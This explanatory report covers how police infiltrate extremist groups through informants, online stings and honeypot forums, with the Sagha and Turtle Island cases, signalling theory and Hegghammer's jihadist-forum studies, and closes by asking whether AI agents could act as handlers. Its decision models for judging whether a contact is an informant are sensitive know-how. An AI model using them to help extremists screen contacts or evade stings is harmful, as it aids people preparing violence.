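# Extremists' distrust of anonymous online contacts, and what it means for AI agents

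## Background on informants, online stings and AI agents

For decades, police and security services have sent people with false identities among political extremists, first in meeting rooms and later in online forums and chat groups. Anyone who plans political violence therefore has reason to fear that an unknown contact works for the state. Now that AI systems can write messages, run accounts and make payments with little supervision, an anonymous account that offers help may claim to be an AI.

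Fear of informants might limit how far extremists cooperate with an anonymous AI agent, and a security service might be able to pose as such an agent to catch people preparing an attack. Whether either is true depends first on how infiltration by humans works. Much of the public record on this comes from the United States, where an FBI agent seeking an arrest warrant must set out the evidence in a sworn statement, which courts usually release after the arrest.

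### Informants, undercover officers and handlers

An informant is a private person who secretly reports to the police or a security service, whether for money, for leniency in their own case, or out of conviction. The FBI calls informants "confidential human sources". An undercover officer is a state employee who hides that role, and the FBI calls those who work on the internet "online covert employees". One investigation may use both. The Justice Department's complaint against Thomas Osadzinski, whom prosecutors accused of attempting to support a foreign terrorist organisation, draws on his messages with online covert employees and an informant.

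An officer draws a salary whatever the suspect does, while an informant often gains from a case. Rick Smith, a former FBI agent, told The Intercept for *Longtime Paid FBI Informant Was Instrumental in Terror Case* (2025) that informants are essential to police work but are either compromised in some way or working for pay.

A handler is a person or system that directs someone else's clandestine acts, often from a distance. Examples include an FBI agent who runs an informant and a member of a terrorist group who sends instructions to an attacker in another country. A sting is an operation in which the state, concealing its role, gives a suspect the chance to commit or prepare a crime and records the response. Much infiltration involves no sting, since an informant may only listen and report. In a sting, the informant or officer often plays the handler, recruiter or supplier the suspect hoped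 to meet.

### From COINTELPRO to the stings after 2001

The FBI's best-known programme of political infiltration, COINTELPRO (short for "counterintelligence program"), ran from 1956 to 1971. It began with the Communist Party and grew to include the Ku Klux Klan, Black nationalist organisations, civil rights leaders and the student left. Informants supplied much of the information, and agents also forged letters and spread rumours to turn members against each other. The FBI wanted activists to be suspicious, and a 1970 bureau newsletter recommended more interviews with them to feed their paranoia and suggest that an agent stood behind every mailbox. Burglars took the newsletter from an FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania, in 1971 and sent it to the press.

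PATCON, short for "Patriot conspiracy", came two decades later. In the early 1990s, FBI agents invented a white supremacist group and posed as its members to get close to armed far-right groups.

After the attacks of September 2001 the FBI made it its job to prevent attacks and used informants in stings more often, as The Intercept reported in *Undercover FBI Agents Swarm the Internet Seeking Contact With Terrorists*. Opinions of the results differ sharply. In 2015 an informant contacted Alexander Ciccolo, an Islamic State (ISIS) sympathiser, and offered him guns for an attack. Agents arrested Ciccolo on 4 July after he collected the guns. James Comey, then the FBI's director, counted the case among several in which the bureau had disrupted efforts to kill people, according to The Intercept's *FBI Stings Zero In on ISIS Sympathizers* (2017). In the earlier case of the Newburgh Four, an informant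 drew four men into a plot against synagogues and an Air Force base. A federal judge later released them early on compassionate grounds and called the affair an "FBI-orchestrated conspiracy", according to The Intercept. The legal objection to such stings is entrapment, which means that the state caused a crime the accused would not otherwise have committed. Aziz (2023), who built a database of 646 federal terrorism-related cases against Muslims from 2001 to 2021, argues that prosecutors answer this objection by presenting a defendant's old social media posts as proof that the defendant was willing.

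Muslims were the most frequent targets in these years, but extremists of any persuasion can point to a case on their own side. In 2008 the FBI arrested two activists, Brad Crowder and David McKay, over a plan to use petrol bombs at the Republican National Convention, which they had decided not to carry out. The informant, Brandon Darby, was a prominent figure in anarchist circles in Texas and Louisiana, and the two younger men saw him as a mentor and wanted to impress him. After the Capitol riot of January 2021 the bureau told its informants that right-wing extremism was now a priority, and under the second Trump administration attention has turned to the left again, The Intercept reported.

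### Net Talon and the rules for posing online

Darby had a name and a history that his targets could admire, which an online contact usually lacks. Since 2008 the FBI's Counterterrorism Division has coordinated online operations through the Net Talon National Initiative, in which informants, linguists and undercover employees pose as ordinary internet users and study how terrorists use particular platforms. The Intercept described the programme from a secret FBI policy guide dated April 2015. According to the guide, employees could claim credit for the time they spent online, the number of their posts, the extremist venues they identified and the personas they created.

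The guide sets different limits for FBI employees and informants. An employee may enter a forum only when it is relevant to an investigation, and may not chat with someone outside that investigation to gather intelligence on them. But to build "bona fides", which make a false identity credible, employees may post and talk to bystanders without limit. If something suspicious comes up, they can open a new investigation. Informants have more freedom and may engage a target without limit during an "assessment", a preliminary inquiry that the FBI can start on a loose tip. Michael German, a former FBI agent then at the Brennan Center for Justice, objected that this leaves a shady period before the official operation begins, and that the suspect then seems ready to commit a crime rather quickly. The FBI disputed the suggestion of looser standards and told The Intercept that the same rules apply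 online and offline.

The guide includes a complaint that the FBI was wasting resources on investigating its own online identities. An FBI official told The Intercept that agents had opened cases on people who seemed very extreme on some forum, then found that the accounts belonged to a local police department or a friendly foreign service. If professionals with access to government records made this mistake, an ordinary forum member had little chance of avoiding it. The anecdote doesn't show how often this happened, however, and the guide is more than ten years old.

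### How an online sting proceeds: the Sagha case

An online sting tends to begin with a lead, followed by first contact under a false identity. A long conversation then leads to a recorded statement of intent, a concrete step by the suspect, and arrest. The case of Mohamed Sagha, a 22-year-old from Wayne, New Jersey, follows this order closely. Prosecutors charged him in June 2026 with one count of attempting to provide material support to ISIS. In American law, "material support" covers almost any property or service, from weapons to communications equipment. The details that follow are allegations, and the Justice Department's *Passaic Man Charged with Attempting to Provide Material Support to ISIS* (2026) notes that the law presumes Sagha innocent.

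The FBI agent Welter (2026) did not explain in *Criminal Complaint* how the bureau first noticed Sagha. Sagha and a paid FBI informant were in contact from about October 2025, starting on a social media platform that Welter did not name. The informant had worked for the bureau before and used devices it had approved for recording.

The informant presented himself as a member of ISIS throughout the conversation, which lasted almost eight months. In January 2026 he wrote that he had reached his destination, which Welter takes to mean ISIS territory in Syria. He sent a photograph of himself in a truck with an ISIS flag and told Sagha to delete it. In early March he sent another, of a masked man with a rifle leaning against a vehicle under the same flag. He did not claim high rank, and told Sagha he was not the leader of his group.

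During these exchanges, according to Welter, Sagha said that he wanted to help a member of an ISIS supporters' chat group attack a place of worship. He was also considering his own attack, possibly on a National Guard site or a Jewish place of worship, and shared images of both, saying they were near his home. In February he described a plan to meet another supposed ISIS supporter, whom he had also met on the platform, in Canada and travel with them to Syria. He had told this person that he had a contact in Syria, apparently the informant. Sagha could thus use the informant's invented identity as a recommendation to a second stranger. He left home on 9 March but could not carry out the plan and returned.

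Sagha was charged over a much smaller step than anything he had talked about. On 31 May he and the informant discussed a virtual private network (VPN), which hides a user's location and online activity. The informant mentioned that an ISIS office had recommended such services. Sagha offered to pay, bought a subscription for up to five "brothers", sent it to the informant, and the next day explained how to use it. On 8 June he appeared in federal court, where a judge ordered his detention. Prosecutors did not charge him with plotting an attack. The single count is based on the VPN subscription and carries a maximum of twenty years in prison.

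Welter included only what he thought necessary to establish probable cause and summarised most of the conversations, so it is hard to judge how much prompting the informant did. It is unclear from the complaint who first brought up the VPN. According to the complaint, the informant asked Sagha in March to renew his oath to ISIS, but the FBI has no evidence that he did.

In a similar case in California, the contact was an undercover officer. JNS's *California EPA hazardous substances engineer arrested, charged with trying to support ISIS* reports that prosecutors accuse Ammaad Akhtar, a state engineer, of giving money and weapons to an officer he believed was an ISIS member in Iraq. According to the complaint, Akhtar told the officer that he needed to be careful and not get caught, and asked what to do once he had found out where a man he was following lived. If the allegations are true, a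 general fear of the police did not stop him from confiding in this contact.

### Two infiltrators in one small group: the Turtle Island case

Unlike Sagha and Akhtar, who dealt with someone far away, members of the Turtle Island Liberation Front met in person. The anti-capitalist and anti-government group gathered in parks and other places around Los Angeles, and the FBI had people at the meetings. The group was tiny and new. Its Instagram account dated from July 2025 and had just over 1,000 followers even after the arrests made the news. A few members also used an encrypted Signal chat called Order of the Black Lotus, which one of them, Audrey Carroll, described as the group's radical faction.

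FBI agent Thompson (2025) swore in *Criminal Complaint* that on 26 November 2025 Carroll gave an informant a handwritten plan to bomb the sites of two American companies on New Year's Eve. The informant worked for money and had been reporting to the FBI, on this case and others, since about August 2021. On 7 December an undercover FBI employee joined a meeting with the informant, Carroll, Zachary Page and Dante Gaffield, so two of the five people present were working for the FBI. Carroll offered to make more copies of the plan if Gaffield and the undercover employee wanted to take part. Page told the meeting that it was "100,000 percent" certain that the FBI would be onto them.

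The members used aliases and encrypted messages, and their plan covered at length how to avoid leaving evidence. None of this protected them from the informant, who received messages directly from Carroll and passed them on. On 12 December the group drove into the Mojave Desert in two vehicles to build and test explosives, with the informant in one and the undercover employee in the other. Agents arrested Carroll, Page, Gaffield and Tina Lai before they had finished a working device.

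It is still disputed whose plot it was. The Intercept pointed out in December 2025 that the FBI had not explained how it found the group or how long the informant had been close to it before the plan appeared. Gaffield pleaded guilty on 29 October 2026 to providing and attempting to provide material support to terrorists, MyNewsLA reported in *Member of Extremist Group Pleads Guilty to Role in SoCal Bomb Plot* (2026). According to his plea agreement, he thought the group was an advocacy organisation when he first met it in the summer of 2025, but at a meeting in October Carroll argued that peaceful protest was ineffective and called for violence. That meeting took place about a month before the first meeting with the informant that Thompson described, which is somewhat at odds with the idea that the informant suggested violence to the group. It does not settle the dispute, because the date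 when the informant first approached the group is still missing, and a defendant who hopes for a lighter sentence has reasons to accept the prosecutors' version.

A grand jury added terrorism charges on 23 December. Carroll and Page are also charged with conspiracy to use a weapon of mass destruction and could receive life sentences if convicted, according to the Justice Department's *Grand Jury Charges Four Members of Anti-Government Group with Terrorism Felonies* (2025). Both pleaded not guilty, Fox 11 Los Angeles reported in *2 alleged members of Turtle Island Liberation Front plead not guilty*.

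### How common informants are in terrorism cases

Cases like these are common. Mother Jones' *The Informants* (2011) reported a year-long investigation of 508 defendants in the decade after September 2001. The Justice Department had designated 400 of them as terrorism defendants, and the magazine's reporters added 108 whose cases fitted the department's definition of international terrorism (Mother Jones' *Terror Trials by the Numbers*, 2011). Nearly half of the prosecutions involved an informant. Stings accounted for 158 defendants, or 31 per cent, and 49 defendants, about 10 per cent, had joined plots that an FBI operative led. People who argue about stings often quote the figure for informants as if it were the figure for plots led by an operative, although an informant may have done no more than listen.

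*Trial and Terror*, a later project by The Intercept, found a similar share. Stings accounted for more than a third of the more than 800 people the government had prosecuted for terrorism since the 2001 attacks.

The Program on Extremism, a research centre at George Washington University, has a longer series that covers only ISIS cases. In December 2015 The Washington Times (2015) reported the centre's first results, which counted 71 arrests since March 2014, 55 per cent of them in operations that involved undercover work. By June 2020 prosecutors had charged 208 people, and 58 per cent of the cases involved an informant, an undercover agent or both, according to the GW Program on Extremism's *Islamic State in America* (2020). The GW Program on Extremism's *ISIS in America* (2023) puts the figures at 246 people and 57 per cent, or about 140 defendants, as of March 2023. The share hardly changed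 over these years, while the number of cases more than tripled.

According to the 2023 figures, prosecutors accused only 28 per cent of the 246 of plotting an attack in the United States. Even if an informant or undercover agent was involved in every one of those plots, roughly half of the operations would have ended in other charges, such as attempted travel or material support. Sagha's VPN subscription fits that pattern.

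All of these counts start from people whom prosecutors charged. They leave out cases where an officer or informant talked to someone for months and nothing came of it, and attackers whom nobody approached. The 57 per cent figure is therefore not the probability that a stranger in an extremist chat group works for the state. Nobody outside the services knows that probability, and an extremist trying to estimate it has mainly publicised arrests to go by.

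### AI agents, rogue agents and local models

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps using tools such as a browser, accounts or payments. Unlike a simple chatbot, which answers a question and waits for the next one, an agent can look things up, write to people, read their replies and decide what to do next without a person approving each step. In principle it could direct someone else's clandestine acts, so the definition of a handler has to include systems as well as people. The informant in the Sagha case also did most of his or her work remotely, through text, voice calls and a few pictures. Welter's complaint mentions no meeting in person.

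A rogue AI agent is one that runs outside the control of any developer or lawful operator. This includes agents that nobody controls and agents run by criminal or terrorist groups. An agent that oversteps its instructions is not rogue in this sense if its lawful operator can still shut it down.

The person who receives a message cannot see who or what is behind it. An account that calls itself an AI agent might belong to a rogue system, an agent run by a security service, or an officer typing by hand. An AI persona, an invented online identity whose messages an AI system writes, normally passes for a human. A security service posing as a rogue agent would instead claim openly to be a machine and lie about whom the machine worked for.

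A local model is an AI model that runs on the user's own machine, so no outside party sees the conversation. It raises a different problem of trust from an anonymous agent, because the user chose it and isn't talking to a stranger who might be an informant.

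## Why an unknown contact is hard to trust

An informant and a genuine extremist would both claim to be genuine, so the recipient learns very little from a stranger's claim. People face the same problem whenever they have to rely on someone whose motives they cannot observe, and much of the theory about it comes from research on buyers, employers and criminals.

### Signs of trustworthiness and people who copy them

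In an essay that Cook summarises in her introduction to *Trust in Society*, the economist Michael Bacharach and the sociologist Diego Gambetta distinguish two problems of trust. The primary problem is whether a person will do what one needs from them. People can't see motives, so they look for visible signs that tend to go with trustworthiness, such as coming from the same town or clan. The secondary problem, which Bacharach and Gambetta consider the central one, is whether to trust those signs.

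Once people trust a sign, dishonest people have a reason to copy it. Copying the signs of a trustworthy person in order to pass for one is called deceptive mimicry. *Strategic dynamics of social mimicry* (Fearon, 2013) gives examples ranging from a teenager with a fake driving licence to a member of the Irish Republican Army who poses as an uninvolved civilian when he meets the authorities. In a sting, the state deceives the militant, who then has the same problem the authorities had with him, which is telling whether the other person is genuine.

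A costly sign can separate the two types. It is a sign that a genuine person can give and an impostor cannot, or only with difficulty. *Temporal Embeddedness and Signals of Trustworthiness* (Przepiorka and Diekmann, 2013) uses the example of a car dealer. A dealer who knows that his cars are bad cannot afford to offer a three-year guarantee, while an honest dealer can, so the guarantee is some evidence that the dealer is honest. In the paper's model, a sign separates honest people from impostors if it costs more than an impostor would gain by winning the other side's trust, but less than an honest person would gain. If it costs less than either would gain, both may give it, and the other side learns nothing, however expensive the sign is.

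Przepiorka and Diekmann describe a simple laboratory test of trust that Bolle and Kaehler ran in 2007. Some players stood to gain by honouring another player's trust, and others by abusing it. Before the other player decided whether to trust them, they could give a gift that only the honest players could afford. In theory, the gift should matter most when honest players are rare, because people will trust without it when honest players are common. The results were fairly close to this prediction.

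Extremists, unlike the car buyer, have no court to enforce a guarantee. Gambetta's *Codes of the Underworld* (2009) starts from the fact that people planning crimes cannot advertise openly or ask an official body to certify quality and settle disputes. They have to judge each other by signs, which the police are also trying to learn.

### Al-Qaida's recruiters in Saudi Arabia

Hegghammer (2013) applied this theory to terrorist groups in *The recruiter's dilemma*. Earlier research had asked how rebel leaders keep out opportunists who lack commitment. Hegghammer added the threat from spies and informants, who may show every sign of commitment while lying about which side they are on.

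Hegghammer studied al-Qaida on the Arabian Peninsula, which operated in Saudi Arabia from 2002 to 2006. The group was far weaker than the state it fought, so its recruiters had much to fear from infiltrators. It also left an unusually full record. Hegghammer had its entire propaganda output, including 52 magazine issues, 26 statements, 60 theological treatises and 18 films. Most accounts of how people joined appear in biographies of dead members, and others in interviews with active members and reports on operations. He also used Saudi media interviews with captured members, which were part of a government campaign to encourage defections.

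Hegghammer used this material to draw up a list of 260 people and a core sample of the 69 most active and best-known fighters, for whom the information was more complete. At least 38 of the 69, or 55 per cent, had earlier experience of jihad abroad. Hegghammer regards this experience as the most reliable sign of commitment available to the recruiters. It demanded a great deal of volunteers, and someone who had never been to a war zone would have found it very hard to fake.

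The 55 per cent fits the theory but doesn't establish it. Veterans of foreign wars already knew each other and had useful skills, so a group that gave no thought to spies might also have enlisted many of them. The core sample consists of the most prominent fighters, and war experience may have helped people become prominent after they joined. A direct test would need a list of the people the recruiters accepted and those they turned away, and no such list exists.

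Hegghammer found no account of the group recruiting anyone online, even though it ran a website, published two magazines every fortnight with the editors' email addresses, and had members on radical discussion forums. Its leaders apologised that they could not accept offers to join made over the internet, and told people to form their own cells. One man became so frustrated with searching for collaborators that he carried out an attack alone. First contact usually took place in private homes or at private lectures, among people who had some connection to each other.

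Hegghammer's explanation is that people can easily lie about themselves, and even more easily online. He takes from Gambetta a distinction between features people are born with, traces that a way of life leaves on them, and words, gestures or clothes that they choose to make a statement. Chosen signs are usually the easiest for impostors to copy, and a text message contains little else. Hegghammer's later study, *Interpersonal Trust on Jihadi Internet Forums*, supports the same explanation.

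He considers two other explanations, that the leaders preferred to meet people in person or that they feared electronic tracing. He rejects both because the group used the internet heavily for everything else. His rejection of the tracing explanation seems too quick. Someone can post a magazine from a borrowed computer without exchanging messages with anyone, while recruitment takes a long exchange with a person who may be recording it. Fear of tracing and fear of impostors could both have kept recruiters offline, and his evidence does not show whether one or both did.

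Hegghammer's study has other limits, most of which he states himself. He studied one group in one country, and he expects the signs of trustworthiness to differ elsewhere, since what is hard to fake in one society may be easy to fake in another. He had no first-person account by any of the group's recruiters, so he inferred their reasoning from whom they recruited and what the group published. The propaganda has an ideological slant, and the interviews with prisoners served the government. The group may also have kept quiet about any recruits it found online. On the other hand, he had collected the data for an earlier study with a different question, which makes it less likely that he picked cases to suit the theory.

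### When cooperation is worth the risk

Hegghammer's account explains what recruiters look for, but leaves open how sure they have to be. A simple model of a bet gives an answer. Suppose that someone has to decide whether to cooperate with an unknown contact. If the contact is genuine, cooperation brings a gain, B. If the contact is false it brings a loss, L, such as a long prison sentence. Let q be the probability that the contact is false, and let refusing count as zero. The expected value of cooperating is then

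(1 − q) × B − q × L

This is greater than zero only if

q < B / (B + L)

In 1990, the sociologist James Coleman based his model of trust on weighing expected gains against expected losses. The threshold in Przepiorka and Diekmann's model reduces to the same rule when the two sides meet only once. The calculation doesn't require the contact to be human, so it can also apply to an AI agent.

The rule becomes strict when the possible loss is large. Suppose, using invented numbers, that B is 1 and L is 9. The limit is then 1/(1 + 9), or 10 per cent. If more than one contact in ten is false, the expected loss from cooperating exceeds the expected gain, even if almost nine in ten are genuine. If L is 99, the limit drops to 1 per cent. Someone who cannot carry out a plan alone may value a helper more, which raises the limit. If B is 3 and L is 9, the limit is 25 per cent.

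Now suppose that before seeing any sign the person puts q at 30 per cent. With B at 1 and L at 9, the expected value of cooperating is 0.7 − 2.7, or −2, and the person should refuse. Whether a sign can change this depends on how often each type of contact gives it. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the new value of q after the person sees the sign:

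q after the sign = (q × share of impostors who give it) / (q × share of impostors who give it + (1 − q) × share of genuine contacts who give it)

If 90 per cent of genuine contacts and 5 per cent of impostors give the sign, q falls from 30 per cent to 0.015/(0.015 + 0.63), or about 2.3 per cent. That is well below the 10 per cent limit, so the expected value of cooperating becomes positive, at about 0.77. If 90 per cent of both types give the sign, q stays at 30 per cent. The table also includes an intermediate case and the results when the contact does not give the sign.

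| Genuine contacts who give the sign | Impostors who give it | q if the contact gives it | q if the contact does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 30% | 30% |
| 90% | 50% | 19% | 68% |
| 90% | 5% | 2.3% | 80% |

In the middle row the sign still carries information, but not enough to make cooperation worthwhile. For q to fall to 10 per cent, fewer than about 23 per cent of impostors can be able to give the sign. A sign can therefore stop working well before all impostors have learned to copy it. If L is 99, the limit is 1 per cent, and even the sign in the bottom row is too weak. An extremist may therefore trust a contact enough to talk about politics but not nearly enough to take part in a crime.

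### Why the share of impostors changes

The 30 per cent in this example is an assumption. In practice, the share of impostors depends partly on how people respond to them. Fearon compares the situation to poker, where players gain by bluffing if nobody calls and by calling if everybody bluffs.

In his model a target meets people who all claim to belong to a certain group and must decide whether to investigate them. An investigation costs d. An impostor who gets through costs the target l, and an investigation misses an impostor with probability p. The target gains from investigating only if the share of impostors is above

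d / (l × (1 − p))

If an undetected impostor does 20 times as much harm as an investigation, and investigations catch half of all impostors (invented numbers again), this threshold is 10 per cent.

Three outcomes are possible. In the first, there are few potential impostors or they can do little harm, so the target investigates nobody and every impostor who tries gets through. In the second, more is at stake, so the target investigates some people. The share of impostors then settles at the threshold, because targets check more when it rises, which deters impostors, and check less when it falls. Fearon concludes that the share in this second outcome depends on how much the target stands to lose and how burdensome checking is, not on how badly impostors want to get through. A target with more to lose therefore faces a smaller share of impostors. In the third, the target investigates everyone,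 but impostors keep coming because their chance of success is good enough or they lose little by failing.

Fearon had mainly governments in mind as targets, so the model needs care when the target is an extremist and the impostor is the state. An undercover officer whom a suspect identifies online may lose an account and some months of work, which is little compared with what the suspect can lose. Checks that consist only of more text are also unlikely to be very accurate. Both points make the last outcome plausible for online stings, with suspicion general and the stings continuing. But Fearon's target has to deal with everyone who turns up, whereas an extremist can refuse all strangers and forgo any genuine help they might have brought. Fearon also assumes that targets' beliefs match the true share of impostors, which extremists have no good way to learn from publicised arrests.

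### The handler's risk

A genuine handler also has to decide whether to trust the recruit. Hegghammer points out that the police can catch a recruiter while he is approaching a stranger, and that a new member who is an informant harms the whole organisation. The Saudi group seems to have tried recruiting in mosques in the summer and early autumn of 2002, then largely stopped when policing became stricter that October.

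Each side has its own gain, loss and estimate of q, and cooperation starts only if both find it worthwhile. Suppose the recruit will accept up to a 10 per cent chance that the other is false, while the handler will accept only 5 per cent because the handler has a network to protect. If each puts the chance at 8 per cent, the recruit will agree and the handler will refuse, even if both are genuine.

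"Jane", an organisation that helped women in the United States obtain abortions when they were illegal, before Roe v. Wade in 1973, shows how such a network can function outside terrorism. Doctors had to trust patients not to reveal their names, patients had to trust the doctors' skill, and the women who ran the network had to trust both. Carol Heimer, in a chapter on Jane that Cook also summarises, argues that people in such situations try to reduce either their uncertainty about others or their own vulnerability. In the decision rule, they lower q or L. Jane's organisers learned each doctor's reputation by asking patients afterwards how the doctor had treated them. Modern societies rely more on reducing vulnerability, through contracts and insurance. These are of little use to someone planning an attack, because no insurer will cover the risk of prison.

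The danger of joining can also help a group choose its members. *Good Times and Bad Apples* (Hanson, 2020) compares rebel recruitment under crackdowns and truces, with cases from Northeast India. Under lenient treatment, Naga rebel groups gained money and recruits but became less disciplined and more divided. A crackdown can screen out poor recruits and leave a stronger organisation, because joining despite a high risk of arrest is a sign of commitment. This works less well against informants, because someone sent by the police does not face the same risk.

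The same asymmetry applies when a police officer poses as a handler. A genuine handler within reach of the police has to fear that the recruit will report him, but the officer does not. A genuine handler in a distant country may also have little to fear. This lets him approach more people, but it makes his willingness to approach them weaker evidence that he is genuine.

### Where the model fails

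The rule describes the sensible thing to do, given a person's aims and beliefs. It predicts behaviour only if people estimate q reasonably well, take L seriously and weigh the two against each other, which they often do not.

People can misjudge q by treating a sign as informative when an impostor could give it as easily as a genuine contact. For example, an informant paid to talk can supply months of friendly conversation, which may feel like proof. If the FBI's account of the Sagha case is right, the informant's messages and photographs belong close to the top row of the table.

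There is also good evidence that people do not trust by calculation alone. In *Trust versus Rationality*, Dunning, Schlösser and Fetchenhauer argue from experiments with economic games that both social norms and self-interest drive trust. Przepiorka and Diekmann found something similar when they tested their own model in the United Kingdom, Russia and Switzerland. They expected that letting players send a costly sign would raise the overall level of trust, but it did not, and under some conditions trust fell. They attribute this to the many players who could have profited by abusing trust but honoured it for unselfish reasons, which made a sign less useful for telling trustworthy players from untrustworthy ones. Laboratory players who risk small sums are a poor guide to people who risk prison, and a sign should matter more where trust is low to begin with. Still, the model's prediction failed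 in a simple game with known payoffs, so it probably won't be very precise in an extremist chat group.

B and L also depend on perception, which the other person can influence. *A perceptional view of the Coleman model of trust* examines people who recruit others into network marketing, where sellers earn money by bringing in more sellers. Recruiters told stories that made an apparent cost, having to sign up friends and family, look like a benefit. Once the recruits saw it that way, joining became rational by Coleman's rule. A handler who persuades someone that an attack will bring glory, or that prison is an honour, would change the calculation in the same way without giving any evidence that the handler is genuine.

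Finally, someone may know the risk and go ahead. According to the FBI's complaint, Zachary Page of the Turtle Island group went along to test explosives only days after predicting that the bureau would be onto them. He may have meant that the FBI would investigate after the attack, not that anyone in the room was working for it. In that case he expected trouble in general but still had a low q for the people beside him. He may also have thought the cause was worth a prison sentence, which would make L small to him. Or he may never have weighed the two at all. All three readings are compatible with the rule, and an observer who sees only his decision cannot tell which is correct.

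## What infiltration has done to extremists' behaviour online

If extremists even roughly follow the decision rule, members of a heavily policed forum should refuse dealings that could send them to prison and continue the rest. Hegghammer found roughly this pattern in *Interpersonal Trust on Jihadi Internet Forums*, which covers Arabic-language forums from 2006 to 2011. Distrust was high, direct recruitment was rare, and trust fell further as the authorities policed the forums more heavily. In 2014 jihadists were still using the forums, but mainly to share propaganda and debate ideology rather than to recruit or coordinate operations. In a talk reported by the Yale Daily News, Hegghammer said that distrust had grown "to the point of paranoia" in the late 2000s and that he saw a rising proportion of accusations.

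Distrust can make people withdraw from online contact, quarrel and accuse each other, keep to low-risk activity, or act alone. The evidence for these effects is uneven, and some of it comes from places where people still trusted strangers with a lot.

### What forum members still trusted

Forum members remained fairly confident that the propaganda they saw was authentic. Hegghammer attributes this to institutions that vetted the material and video formats that were hard to fake. Al-Fajr, the official distribution channel for al-Qaida and its affiliates, probably did much of the vetting. *The Vulnerabilities of Online Terrorism* (Torres Soriano, 2012) describes a pyramid in which a few forums received material directly from armed groups and thousands of other sites copied it. A member who found a video on one of those few forums could be fairly sure where it came from without knowing anything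 about the person who posted it.

The system sometimes failed. Two completely different versions of issue 14 of *Voice of Jihad*, al-Qaida's magazine in Saudi Arabia, appeared online at the same time, and Torres Soriano counts the fake as an intelligence operation. The publishers responded by naming a single legitimate source for the magazine. An organisation could repair trust in its publications this way, but an individual member had no comparable way to prove who he was. Watching a video is also much less risky than answering a recruiter, so viewers did not need to be very sure it was genuine. Hegghammer made his judgement about video before AI systems could produce convincing footage of people.

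The trust that remained between individuals rested on reputation systems and on a few signs of trustworthiness that took a lot of time to give. That time is hard to find for a volunteer with a job and a family, but easier for an informant or officer who is paid for it. Still, a security service can employ only so many people who write convincingly in Arabic for years, which may be why members kept some faith in long-standing accounts.

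### Inside the Ansar al-Mujahideen forum

Hegghammer worked from open sources, and anyone who recruits for an armed group has good reason to do it in private. A Spanish trial exposed private messages from one leading forum, Ansar al-Mujahideen. Spain's Civil Guard arrested the forum's webmaster, Faisal Errai, in August 2010. He later told the police where he had hidden a memory card with ten backups of the forum, including users' private messages. The backups held 13,018 entries from November 2008 to January 2010, and investigators translated about a thousand pages of them. *The Hidden Face of Jihadist Internet Forum Management* (Torres-Soriano, 2014) draws on the complete case file.

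The administrators spent more effort on keeping out infiltrators than on policing doctrine. They took away one user's access to restricted sections because his questions reminded them of an intelligence service, and they deleted links to jihadist sites they didn't know in case the sites were traps. One administrator complained that he had to edit videos alone because everyone was afraid of going to jail for uploading one. Torres-Soriano concludes that infiltration and frequent arrests made members reluctant to take on responsibility, and that the precautions slowed the admission of newcomers and intimidated existing users. These messages are good evidence of a shift to low-risk activity, because the administrators were complaining to each other and weren't trying to impress the public.

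The same file shows that strangers trusted each other a great deal. Errai ran the forum with collaborators whose names and locations he did not know. One of them, whom he knew as sami123, turned out to live about 100 kilometres away. Errai recruited volunteers and arranged routes to Afghanistan, Chechnya and Somalia. He also put people with complementary skills in touch for attacks in Europe, including a group that planned to strike in Belgium. He had no religious training or combat experience, and rose through what he called five years at the computer screen. According to Torres-Soriano, taking part in a forum was enough to qualify someone to join an armed group.

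That seems to conflict with Hegghammer's finding that direct recruitment was rare. Both may be right, since a handful of recruits would have been a tiny share of the forum's roughly 5,500 registered users. Hegghammer may also have missed recruitment that took place in private messages. The evidence of recruitment may be skewed too, because investigators chose which messages to translate, and Errai, who faced possible extradition to Morocco, had reason to tell them what they wanted to hear. Neither study gives a count of recruits that would resolve the conflict.

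### Forums run as traps

Some of the forums that jihadists feared were traps, which security services call honeypots. The Saudi government and the CIA set one up to uncover plots in Saudi Arabia, according to Nextgov's *Dismantling of Saudi-CIA Web site illustrates need for clearer cyberwar policies* (2010), an extract from a Washington Post report. By early 2008 senior American military officials were convinced that extremists were using the site to plan attacks on US forces in Iraq. The people running the operation defended it as a source of intelligence, but the Pentagon shut the site down with a cyberattack, as Torres Soriano recounts. He also describes a fake jihadist site that the Dutch intelligence service AIVD used to collect visitors' details and infect their computers with spyware. OODA Loop reported that Mick Keelty, then Australia's federal police commissioner, said publicly that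 his force had set up its own websites while working with foreign countries.

*Spy Forums*, a Jihadica blog post about the Saudi-CIA site, says the operation lasted for years. This is evidence that visitors were not wary enough, because a trap works only while they trust it. The post also points out that a forum's texts and videos can be genuine no matter who runs it, which is another reason why trust in propaganda could outlast trust in people.

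Extremists suspected many more traps than there were. Al-Ekhlaas, a major forum, went offline in September 2008, and when it later reappeared, some jihadists thought it was the work of American intelligence, according to The Daily Beast. CBS News' *Post Warns Internet Forum Is Infiltrated by Saudi Intelligence* reported that a member of another forum had warned that Saudi intelligence ran the site "Ana Al Muslim" and that many supporters had been arrested after taking part in it. The Jamestown Foundation described forum members' lists of governments they believed were watching them, including those of Morocco, Israel and the United States.

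Torres-Soriano (2022), in *How to Erode Terrorists' Trust in Cyberspace*, argues that suspicion alone did much of the damage. Genuine forums limited their content to registered users and watched them more closely, which made discussion duller and drove people away. He considers the forums marginal today. Torres-Soriano (2023), in *The Role of Honeypots and Sabotage in State-Based Operations Against Online Jihadism*, credits such operations between 2001 and 2020 with considerable success, but warns that most of the information comes from deliberate leaks by the services, whose accounts are usually triumphalist. Jihadists also exaggerate the services' reach, to excuse their own mistakes. Because both sides have a motive to overstate the operations' effect, their agreement is weak evidence of it.

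### Quarrels and false accusations

In mid-2006 members of the Tajdeed forum accused a rival, al-Hesbah, of letting in Saudi intelligence, and blamed it for the arrest of 40 militants. Torres Soriano presents the dispute as an example of how fear of infiltration sets jihadists against each other. But the accusers may have been right, since Jihadica and two other specialists thought al-Hesbah was probably the forum that the CIA and the Saudis ran, which the Washington Post had not named.

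A quarrel over al-Qaida's English-language magazine *Inspire* had less basis in fact. In the summer of 2010 readers found that most of the first issue was unreadable. Moderators of al-Falloja, then the main jihadist forum, announced that the file was infected and soon afterwards that someone had compromised the forum. Users panicked, the site crashed, and other forums went offline as a precaution. Al-Falloja returned in July, but al-Fajr had stopped supplying it with propaganda, and about a month later the administrators announced its closure. A year later the press reported that Britain's MI6 had replaced pages of the magazine with garbled code from a website of cupcake recipes. The jihadists lost their leading forum largely because of how they reacted to a fairly small act of sabotage.

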